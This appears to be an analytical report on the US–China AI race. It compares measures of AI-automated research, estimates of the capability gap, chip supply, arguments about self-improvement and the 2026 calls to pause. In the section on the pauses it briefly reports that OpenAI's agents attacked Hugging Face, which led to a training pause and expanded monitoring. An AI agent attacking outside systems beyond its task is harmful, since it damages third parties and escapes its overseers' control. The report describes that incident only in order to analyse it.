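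Z.ai's plan for the role of self-improvement is closer to OpenAI's than to Meta's, while Meta's emphasis on use is closer to AI Plus than to OpenAI's research target. The contrast between an American race to AGI and a Chinese focus on applications describes governments and national economies better than individual companies. *The AI Race Goes Global*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, draws the contrast at the national level. It summarises a working paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, who argue that China treats AI as an input to production, while America's service economy and private investors favour AI for cognitive work.

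Chinese and American developers differ more clearly in whether they release model weights. Most leading Chinese developers publish theirs, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models closed. Brookings reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, attributes the Chinese releases to separate commercial motives. Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted other developers to build on its models.

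### Why the shares of AI-written code have no ranking

MiniMax, Anthropic and Google have each said how much of their code AI writes, but they count different things. MiniMax says AI writes 80 percent of its newly committed code. Anthropic says AI wrote more than 80 percent of the lines it merged into production in May 2026. Google's figure is much older than the other two. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted.

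In a hypothetical example, a company commits 1,000 lines of code, 800 of them written by AI. It then merges 400 of the AI-written lines and all 200 of the human-written lines. AI has written 80 percent of the committed code but only 67 percent of the merged code.

Anthropic's figures depend on which code is counted. Its leaders have put Claude's share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The figure for production code is lower, partly because Anthropic cannot trace every line and partly because some of the lines it does not credit to Claude come from other software rather than people. Each company also does its own counting, so the figures do not show whether MiniMax or Anthropic has automated more of its programming.

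The amount of code is also a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But in a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised output about fourfold, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

### Measures of automated research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more than programming. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that it uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, or "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude reached AL4 for 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.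 More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

AL4 does not correspond to Level 4 in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, where a system chooses how it adapts after release. A Claude agent that speeds up a training program at an engineer's request could be rated AL4 and still be at Level 1 or 2 on the Chinese scale. The index is also hard to compare with MiniMax's claim that M2.7 could handle 30 to 50 percent of the work in certain research settings, because MiniMax described what its model could do in settings it had selected, while Anthropic rated work already done.

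Anthropic bases its ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company released other measurements with the index, including the share of research computing power that went to safety, about 6 percent in a sample week in July.

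OpenAI measures how long its agents run. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. An agent may produce less in that time than a person would, and OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up by less than such figures suggest. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

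Controlled tests provide better evidence of ability. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the scoring scale, 0 percent was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100 percent was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

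Deciding what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude Mythos Preview for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20 percent of the time. The 64 percent figure therefore measures only how often Claude might improve on a poor decision.

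METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised the sample size, questions and framing of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. OpenAI's agent-workdays and MiniMax's percentages also call for caution, because the companies chose what to count.

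### How far behind Chinese models are

The most recent estimates from four evaluators mostly put the gap between American and Chinese models at somewhere from four to eight months.

| Evaluator | What it compares | Estimate | Time in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Combined results from many benchmarks | 6–7 months | November |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks | 4–7 months | July |
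| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five fields | About 8 months | Spring |
| Artificial Analysis | Average scores on a set of tests | 47 points against 65 | November |

The November figures come from *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), whose headline gives a possible gap of up to nine months.

CAISI, a US government body, tested DeepSeek's V4 in cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older, although in mathematics it nearly matched the best American models. Some of CAISI's tests were private, so developers could not practise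 on them, which may explain part of the difference from DeepSeek's own results.

The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda. CAISI reported a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis, a private benchmarking company, showed a fairly constant one at the time.

The British estimate is lower partly because the institute measured only cyber tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, but it presents this as a comparison of general ability. CAISI counted cybersecurity among V4's weaker fields, so the two bodies' tests or choice of comparison models must also differ.

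The date of a test affects the measured gap as much as the choice of test does. Suppose a Chinese laboratory releases a model every six months, and each one matches an American model released five months earlier. An evaluator would find a gap of five months on release day and almost 11 months on the day before the next release, even though neither country had changed its pace.

Similarly, Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's K3 third in the world in July, but newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The group of Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year probably also influenced Graylin's estimate of two to three months, published in the spring.

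How many months the 18-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index represents depends on how fast American scores rise. The gap would equal six months if they rose by three points a month and nine months if they rose by two.

Percentages are even less reliable. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. A figure of that size is easy to get from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Stanford HAI (2026) gives Anthropic's best rating in March as 1,503 and Alibaba's as 1,449. The difference is 3.6 percent of the higher rating. Arena uses Elo ratings, which come from chess, and in that system only the difference between two ratings has a meaning:

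chance that Anthropic's model wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−54/400)) ≈ 58%

Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave this chance at 58 percent but shrink the gap to 2.2 percent. Voters' preferences are also weak evidence of whether a model can finish a long coding task.

Epoch AI's estimate is the best single figure for general ability, because it is recent and draws on many benchmarks. But all these evaluators mainly compare released models. If American laboratories keep stronger models for internal use longer than Chinese ones do, the real gap in research is larger than the estimates.

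### Investment and chips

The four American companies' $650 billion for 2026 averages $162.5 billion each. Alibaba's plan averages $17.5 billion a year, about one-ninth as much. Graylin puts the American total higher, at more than $800 billion a year for 2025 to 2027. Both totals include data centres that also serve customers of existing products, so neither is a budget for AGI. Brookings cites a projection that American spending on AI computing infrastructure will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029.

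China's state investment does not fill this gap in frontier computing. Chen and Rithmire count more than 2,000 government guidance funds, which have put trillions of yuan into strategic sectors such as semiconductors and robots. In one of their cases, the city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan (about $28 million) in the robot maker UBTECH to bring its robots into local car factories. UBTECH's plant there reportedly made its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth in December. The money supports industrial use, as AI Plus intends, but does little for language-model developers.

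China also spreads its computing power over more developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American "frontier champions" against a changing group of dozens of Chinese competitors. Gul sees the number as a strength, and one company's failure does matter less when there are many others. However, dozens of developers with modest clusters cannot easily do a training run that needs one very large cluster.

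American export controls are a major reason for the shortage, but not the only one. After Washington relaxed its rules to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry and required companies to get approval for purchases. Remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China when Graylin wrote in the spring. Graylin estimates that Chinese alternatives are one to two generations behind the best Western products. By November, Chinese laboratories also faced curbs on renting chips, according to Ahmed.

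The shortage has pushed Chinese developers to get more out of each chip. One method is quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, one terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4. Brookings reports that Alibaba's 8-bit Qwen models need half the memory without losing performance, and that Moonshot applied the technique during training to produce a model that runs at 4 bits.

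Graylin argues that the controls have failed to preserve the American lead, because the gap narrowed from 12–14 months while the controls became stricter. This shows that they did not stop Chinese progress, but not how much smaller the gap would have been without them. Liang's complaint that DeepSeek lacked the resources to train larger models suggests that the shortage had some effect.

### Would self-improvement widen a lead in computing power?

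AI laboratories now need both researchers and computing power. If AI agents did the researchers' work, the amount of research a laboratory could do would depend on its computing power. Anthropic expects that under full recursive self-improvement (RSI), the pace of progress would depend entirely on available computing power and on how quickly AI systems found more efficient methods. Chinese companies could then lose one of their main advantages, a large supply of skilled researchers.

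A simple invented formula shows the size of the possible effect:

research speed = √(researchers × computing power)

In a simple model, research speed is proportional to √(researchers × computing power). If laboratory A has nine times as much computing power as laboratory B and the same number of researchers, it works √9 = 3 times as fast. If agents then replace the researchers at both laboratories and A can run nine times as many as B, A works √(9 × 9) = 9 times as fast. Real research will not follow this formula exactly, but A's lead would grow under any formula in which researchers and computing power both matter.

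The most common reply is that efficiency can make up for having fewer chips. If B halves the computation that each agent and experiment requires, A's advantage falls from 9 to 4.5, but it returns to 9 if A adopts the same method. DeepSeek and Moonshot have made real savings, and both have published their methods. Efficiency closes the gap permanently only if the laboratory with fewer chips keeps finding methods that its competitor cannot copy.

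Chinese laboratories' openness also helps their competitors. Graylin expects most advances by Chinese laboratories to flow quickly into American models. For example, the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Chinese companies also learn from one another, as Z.ai and Xiaomi did when they adopted DeepSeek's GRPO. This sharing partly offsets the disadvantage of dividing scarce chips among many developers.

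Distillation lets a follower catch up without repeating all the research behind a leading model. Brookings considers it only a partial explanation for Chinese progress, because Chinese laboratories have also published genuine innovations. Distillation may become harder. American companies have strengthened their defences against it, and in September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. A company could also keep its best model private and use it only to build the next one, leaving competitors with no answers to copy.

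Graylin also doubts that any lead would be decisive, noting that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The comparison shows that a rival can catch up, but the first atomic bombs did not help to design their successors. A better objection is that some parts of research will remain slow. Human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. As long as people do such work, nine times the computing power will produce much less than nine times the progress.

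The measured gaps do not settle the question. They have stayed at several months despite a much larger difference in investment, so computing power has not translated directly into a lead so far. American models pulled ahead again in the autumn of 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported more automation. This would be expected if the argument about RSI is right, but tighter access to chips, defences against distillation or the timing of releases could also have caused it.

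### The pauses of 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to test and strengthen its research environments and expand its monitoring. Other research continued. On August 7, early evidence of dangerous cyber abilities in its Astra model led to further restrictions.

OpenAI's figures for the following week show that such restrictions may do little to reduce total training. In the workloads it analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra had about a quarter of the total beforehand and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI concludes that a debate about pacing has to include what happens to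 the chips that a restriction frees.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk favoured more deliberate development without a halt, according to Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown and said each laboratory should move at the pace that safety required. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months without asking others to do the same.

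No leading Chinese developer is confirmed to have paused training for safety reasons in 2026 or to have publicly joined these calls. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay, it announced fundraising for new models and self-training. Ahmed reports delayed releases at Z.ai in November, but the article is about chips and distillation, not a decision to slow down.

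Chinese companies' silence is weak evidence that they care less about the danger. OpenAI paused after a specific incident, and no Chinese laboratory is known to have had a similar one. Chinese companies also have to satisfy a regulator before they release a model, so they may raise problems with officials in private. Z.ai committed new money to self-training while its American competitors were publicly debating the risks, which is stronger evidence.

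Chinese participation matters to the American proposals to slow or pause AI development. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and outsiders could verify it. It wants such an agreement to include laboratories in several countries, but warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Amodei says American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. By Epoch AI's estimate, a two-week halt would use up about 7 percent of that lead.

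Qian objects in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody has said how large a lead the US would need before slowing down. She put the question to people in Washington who wanted stricter export controls before any slowdown, and none had a clear answer. One way to widen the lead is to advance American AI through recursive self-improvement, which is among the developments a slowdown is supposed to make safer.

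Amodei's calculation also assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep their pace if American ones slowed. If Chinese progress depends as heavily on copying American models as Anthropic claims, a pause would leave Chinese developers with fewer new abilities to copy, and the lead would shrink by less than the length of the pause. If they make most of their progress independently, the lead would shrink more, but measures against distillation would also protect it less.

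## How analysts reach opposite conclusions, and what their sources can show

How much a pause would hurt American companies depends partly on what Chinese laboratories and officials are aiming for. Specialists disagree about those aims even when they have read the same documents. The Wire China (2025) published *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* on September 14. Seventeen days later, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) called AGI a top-priority project for the Party's technology planners.

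### Four assessments

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, builds his case from a long series of official actions. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI in 2023, and a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme that divided the field into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

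Johnson argues that research and adoption are two parts of one strategy. Adoption brings growth and political legitimacy now, while frontier research gives China control of a technology that other countries might withhold. If he is right, evidence that Beijing wants AI in factories is not evidence that it doesn't also want AGI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, responds similarly to American commentators who praised China for putting applications first. It finds that China supports several routes to AGI at once, including systems that use brain-computer interfaces.

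In the Wire China article, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke use AGI to mean AI that at least matches people on most cognitive tasks and gives a crucial strategic advantage to whoever builds it first. A government that believed in such an advantage would have good reason to set a target and concentrate resources on it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke find no AGI target and no sign of a Chinese counterpart to the Manhattan Project. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers see current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. In their account, Chinese AI policy serves economic goals, such as moving away from growth based on low-cost exports.

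In an essay for Brookings, Kyle Chan describes Chinese companies that compete hard to make models efficient, win users and put AI into physical products, without treating AGI as the end goal. DeepSeek's V3.2 model, for example, uses sparse attention, which saves computation by using only part of the model's context at each step. It nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant operates apps by itself. Chan's account explains these choices better than a single race to AGI does, without assuming that the companies lack ambition.

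Qian looks for self-improvement in what laboratories do, whatever they call it. The Shanghai Innovation Institute presented its self-training loop as work on "agentic capability" (能动性) and linked it to AI Plus. Neither the institute nor MiniMax used the Chinese term for RSI, 递归自我改进. Qian does not think they were hiding anything, since engineers who automate software work for practical reasons do not particularly need the American term.

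She therefore warns against searching only for Silicon Valley's vocabulary, which can miss work that an American laboratory would recognise as a step towards AGI. Qian also thinks it is wrong to measure China's determination by how often AGI or RSI appears in plans and speeches.

The vocabulary has changed since Qian wrote. By November 2026, jacquesthibs reported that leaders of Chinese laboratories were discussing RSI openly, and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called it "a very plain idea". One of Qian's observations is therefore out of date, but her warning still holds, because a familiar term can also mislead. ChinaTalk describes an MIIT funding round that included "AGI" alongside the metaverse. The funded projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, about one-hundredth the size of the largest American clusters at the time. An analyst searching by keyword would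 count the round as AGI policy and miss the Shanghai institute's loop.

### Why the assessments differ

Johnson and the Wire China article rely mainly on government documents, while Chan and Qian give more weight to what companies and laboratories build. Much of the disagreement arises when analysts apply conclusions about one group to "China" as a whole. Officials can put adoption first while a state-backed laboratory automates its research.

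DeepSeek shows the danger of that step. According to Graylin, neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about the company's innovations before it became famous in January 2025. An analyst could not have predicted them from China's plans. Graylin also notes that the state can still direct companies when it sees a critical national interest, so how laboratories operate today is not a reliable guide to what would happen in a crisis.

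Qian offers a link between the two levels, finding that the Five-Year Plan's wording closely follows ideas that scientists had already put forward. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed combining general and specialist models in 2024, and the March 2026 plan calls for developing both kinds together. The order of events fits her theory, but a simpler explanation is that the drafters could have taken the idea from MIIT rather than from Zhou. Johnson quotes a June 2025 meeting at which the ministry had already told officials to coordinate general and industry-specific models.

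Definitions explain more of the disagreement. The Wire China article tests for a belief that the first country to build human-level AI gains a crucial advantage. This is a strict test, since a government could want human-level AI without believing that. Johnson's test is looser because he moves between "generalizable intelligence", "general models" and "applied AGI" without defining them, so almost any policy on large models can count as evidence for his case.

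Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, says Americans tend to see the competition as a race to AGI, which he equates with self-improving AI. Z.ai's self-training plan would count under that definition, but a robot laboratory might not. Qian reports that Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2025, expects AGI to sense its physical and social surroundings, act in them and adjust to what happens. The robot laboratory fits that definition better than Z.ai's plan does. American Affairs makes the related criticism that Americans judge the contest by their own standards and rarely by the ones China emphasises.

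Analysts also disagree about whether China's training clusters are modest by choice. Fortune (2026) attributes the emphasis on efficiency and applications to tight capital, scarce computing power and a small domestic profit pool. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate says China was expected to add more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough on paper for ten clusters of 100,000. The chips went into many smaller clusters instead, which the sceptic takes as a sign that no investor believed in AGI strongly enough to combine them.

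The sceptic's total combines chips that differ in important ways. Some are much weaker than others, and many are needed to serve customers. They also belong to different companies, and a laboratory cannot simply borrow a rival's. Liang's complaint that DeepSeek lacked the resources to train larger models is direct evidence of a constraint, at least for that company.

The government has had more choice, as it showed by limiting purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips. Officials who expected AGI within two years would have had a strong reason to let laboratories buy all they could, while officials who expected a contest lasting decades might accept slower training now in exchange for a domestic supply of chips later. The limits are therefore evidence that Beijing does not expect AGI soon, but they do not show that it lacks interest in AGI.

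It can also become hard to tell whether China focuses on adoption by choice or because it lacks chips. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI says that a strategy based on adoption suits China's industrial base, sector-specific data and supply of mid-level talent. A country that adopted this strategy because chips were scarce might keep it after they became plentiful. Looser export controls would therefore lead to much larger training runs only if the chip shortage were still the main obstacle.

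### Two readings of the AI Plus Opinions

Both Johnson and the Wire China authors use AI Plus to support their conclusions. The table compares their main inferences with the text.

| Inference | What the Opinions contain | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson: "applied AGI" is now a national benchmark | Adoption targets for AI devices and agents | No. A country could meet them largely with AI phones |
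| Johnson: AI-native companies should have operating logic "rooted in general intelligence" | Companies whose design and operating logic are "based on AI" | No. Johnson added "general" |
| Johnson: frontier models matter to the plan | Support for new model architectures and very large computing clusters | Yes, though as support for the six fields of use |
| The Wire China: the plan promotes adoption | Six fields of use and two adoption targets | Yes |
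| The Wire China: Beijing increased its support for adoption after Chinese models caught up | No such reason | Possible, but the text cannot confirm it |
| The Wire China: leaders have not made AGI a national target | No mention of AGI | Yes for this document, which cannot rule out a target elsewhere |

Johnson argues that the State Council wants AI to transform the economy and gives agents a large role in this. Agents need capable models, he reasons, so frontier models are central to the plan. Because he treats frontier models as part of the pursuit of AGI, he concludes that the plan's milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 are also milestones for AGI.

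The step from agents to capable models is reasonable. The step from capable models to AGI depends on how AGI is defined, and Johnson does not define it. The last step fails because the State Council set the dates for the spread of devices and agents and for the growth of an "intelligent economy". Johnson also cites the plan's support for scientific models, but that clause is about using AI to make discoveries in other fields.

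The Opinions' clause on talent, which he does not use, is better evidence for his case. It encourages people to explore AI's "uncharted territories" and calls for unconventional ways of developing leading researchers. In a 2018 speech that Johnson quotes, Xi similarly urged scientists to venture into the uncharted zones of AI's frontier. The State Council also promises long-term and "patient" capital for AI. None of these passages mentions AGI, but they show that the leadership wants scientific discoveries as well as customers for AI.

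Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke quote no passage from the Opinions, which came out 19 days before their article. They correctly describe AI Plus as a drive for adoption but do not discuss its clauses on large clusters or basic research. Their account of its timing is only partly convincing. They say Beijing increased its support for adoption after two Chinese models, GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3, matched Western ones in 2024. ChinaTalk notes that AI Plus was already in the government's 2024 work report, months before V3 came out. V3 could have encouraged officials to expand the programme but cannot have led them to start it.

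The authors' broader conclusion depends mostly on evidence outside the Opinions, such as the views of policy advisers and the absence of a Manhattan-style project. The Opinions contain no budget, so such a project would not appear in them even if it existed.

Johnson also contradicts himself about the plan's history. He quotes the term 通用人工智能 from the State Council's 2017 plan as an early sign of the goal, but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. The 2017 text supports the first statement, but his argument that the goal moved from implicit to explicit depends on the second.

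Later events have fit Johnson's predictions better. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentioned general AI, though only as something to explore. Johnson had also predicted more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. Ministries have since set numerical targets for industrial agents, but the plan's clause on general AI has none.

The Wire China reading is closer to the text of the Opinions, so it is a better guide to the programme, but not necessarily to what Chinese laboratories are doing.

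### What each kind of source can establish

| Source | Who produces it | What it can establish | What it leaves out | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official texts | Party and government bodies | Approved goals and responsibilities | Internal disputes, most budgets, secret work | Overstate unity and progress |
| Translations | Research centres, news agencies, volunteers | Roughly what a text contains | Ambiguity in the Chinese | Towards the meaning the translator expects |
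| State media | Party and government outlets | Arguments that officials promote or allow | Failures and most open dissent | Too favourable to current policy |
| Founders' interviews | Company leaders | Stated aims and reasoning | Doubts that could worry investors or officials | Too ambitious, especially during fundraising |
| Listing documents | Companies, with auditors and banks | Revenue, costs, ownership and declared risks | How research spending divides between projects | Hopeful about the market, broad about risks |
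| Technical reports | Model developers | Model design and training methods | Failed runs and many details of the data | Flattering choice of test results |
| Independent tests | Public institutes, research groups, companies | What a released model can do | Unreleased models and developers' intentions | Too low with poor tools, too high if test questions leaked |
| Budget estimates | Governments, banks, analysts | The rough scale of spending | What the money buys | Too high with broad definitions, too low without subsidies |
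| Interviews with researchers | Journalists and scholars | Reasons, constraints and working habits | People who cannot speak freely | Towards the views of accessible contacts |
| Expert surveys | Research groups and pollsters | The spread of opinion among respondents | People who did not answer | Depends on who answers and how the question defines AGI |

#### Official texts, translations and state media

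Translators can change the apparent stakes of a text with one word. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should 占领先机、赢得优势 in AI. Johnson translates this as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", although the Chinese has no word for "decisive". American readers may connect "decisive" with "decisive strategic advantage", a common term in Washington for the permanent lead that AGI might bring. Elsewhere in the same paper, Johnson translates the phrase as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage", which is less likely to suggest that connection.

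Translations of the AI Plus Opinions show a milder version of the problem. CSET's translation of the opening sentence uses "smart economy and smart society", while the bilingual edition of the text (China's State Council, 2025) from Sinocism, a newsletter on China, uses "intelligent economy and intelligent society". Both are reasonable translations of the same Chinese, but "intelligent" suggests something closer to a mind than "smart" does, as in "smartphone".

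American terminology can also mislead readers about Chinese policy. In October 2026 the Party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines with 19 measures on science and industry, including wider use of AI and monitoring of its risks. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* follows the Trump administration in calling AI "super intelligence", even when describing the Chinese guidelines. A reader who missed its explanation of the term could conclude that Beijing had a policy on AI far beyond human ability.

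State media sometimes help to settle what a phrase means, but one article is not enough to establish an official view, because analysts can find support for either side in the People's Daily. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites an article the newspaper published a couple of months after the Politburo called for developing 通用人工智能 in 2023. It explained the term as AI that can do multiple tasks and described the technology as at an early stage. But in February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the same newspaper that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI".

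Admissions of weakness in state media are usually more informative than praise. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) quotes Wang Yiming, an official at a policy research centre, on China's "unique advantages" for AI Plus. He also says the programme will need breakthroughs in basic research and core technologies, and stronger data and computing infrastructure. Since the article promotes the programme, Wang had little reason to exaggerate those needs.

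Official statements to foreigners are also hard to interpret. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had said by early 2025 that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's sceptic takes this as evidence that China is not racing. The believer replies that Chinese officials would say the same if China were racing and they did not want to alarm Washington. Both readings are plausible, so the statement is weak evidence for either.

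#### What companies disclose

Founders may play down their AGI ambitions as well as exaggerate them. Qian lists several reasons for how Chinese companies talk about AGI, including commercial positioning and a wish to match the state's language. When Moonshot's Yang Zhilin called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, he may have been sincere, trying to recruit researchers, or both. A company that depends on government customers might talk about factories instead.

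Prospectuses and annual reports are useful for checking revenue figures because a company faces legal penalties for false ones. Graylin reports that Z.ai earns more than 60 percent of its revenue from systems installed on business customers' own premises, while MiniMax earns about 70 percent from selling access to its models abroad. The documents would show that MiniMax has a commercial reason to please foreign programmers, but not how much of its research budget goes to self-improvement. Their lists of risks are weaker evidence because lawyers tend to include remote dangers to protect the company from lawsuits.

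Technical reports give the best public account of how a model was trained, but a low training cost does not prove that a company found a more efficient method. If a report left out distillation from American models, the company's own methods would look better than they were.

#### Tests and budgets

Independent tests have a clear advantage over company claims because the tester usually has less to gain from a high score. But they measure only a model's ability, not its developer's goals. A developer could match the best American models while caring only about sales, or fall behind while devoting all its resources to AGI.

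Qian points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet commentators keep describing China as about to win. She says they mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and examples for the whole landscape. Readers make the second mistake if they assume that the estimated million new chips all work together, and the third if they treat DeepSeek's success as representative of every Chinese laboratory.

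Budget estimates often depend on what the analyst counts. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years. That is $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, an American data-centre project led by OpenAI and its partners. But the Chinese sum also covers robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. If one-tenth of it went to large training clusters, they would receive $2.8 billion a year, less than 3 percent of Stargate's planned annual spending.

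Both totals were announcements rather than records of spending. ChinaTalk's sceptic puts the cost of China's earlier national AI "megaproject" at only $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects. Estimates can also be too low if they leave out cheap electricity or local subsidies, which reduce what Chinese companies have to spend themselves.

#### Interviews and surveys

Interviews can explain why people act as they do, which budgets and test scores cannot. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) spent two weeks interviewing a dozen specialists because people in the AI industry kept defending American strategy with claims about China while admitting they were not experts on the country. A dozen informed people can correct many errors, but a journalist chooses them, and they are less likely to include scientists in sensitive work.

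Writers may reach the same conclusion because they share contacts. Transformer's article quotes Sheehan and Chan and is based on a forthcoming paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it does not independently confirm what Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in The Wire China. Other coverage reaches a similar conclusion. For example, *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes China as "obsessed with state control and adoption". Articles that agree would be stronger evidence if each relied on different people.

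A survey could test the Wire China claim that most influential advisers do not expect AGI soon. It would need a list of those advisers and enough responses. If nine of 12 randomly chosen advisers said that AGI was not imminent, the result would be 75 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the whole group would run from about 43 to 95 percent. The survey would also have to define 通用人工智能, or some advisers would answer about human-level AI and others about general-purpose models.

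### Who gains from describing a race

American laboratories have used the idea of a Chinese race to AGI since well before China had a leading model. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

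OpenAI continued to use rivalry with China to support its requests in its submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which mentions China more than 30 times. It argued for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright limits on training data. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California AI safety bill would let China take the lead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has used the threat from China to argue for tighter chip controls, which would also hold back his company's competitors.

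Companies that sell to the military have a different interest. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022. The department's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Wang's ratio is hard to reconcile with recent private spending, in which American companies are far ahead, so a reader would need to know what he counted.

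Officials can cite either an American lead or a Chinese threat to support the same policy. Brookings plays recordings of two Trump cabinet members. Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially" and the United States must keep its lead, while Doug Burgum says America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Ryan Hass of Brookings observes that the administration often uses the race to explain its push for more energy and lighter regulation.

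American companies benefit from different accounts of the US-China AI race. Nvidia wants to sell chips abroad and calls export controls "misguided". It prefers to describe the race as a contest over whose technology the world uses, which it can win by selling to China.

Critics of the race story have interests and connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking about AGI and China. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China and wants narrower export controls.

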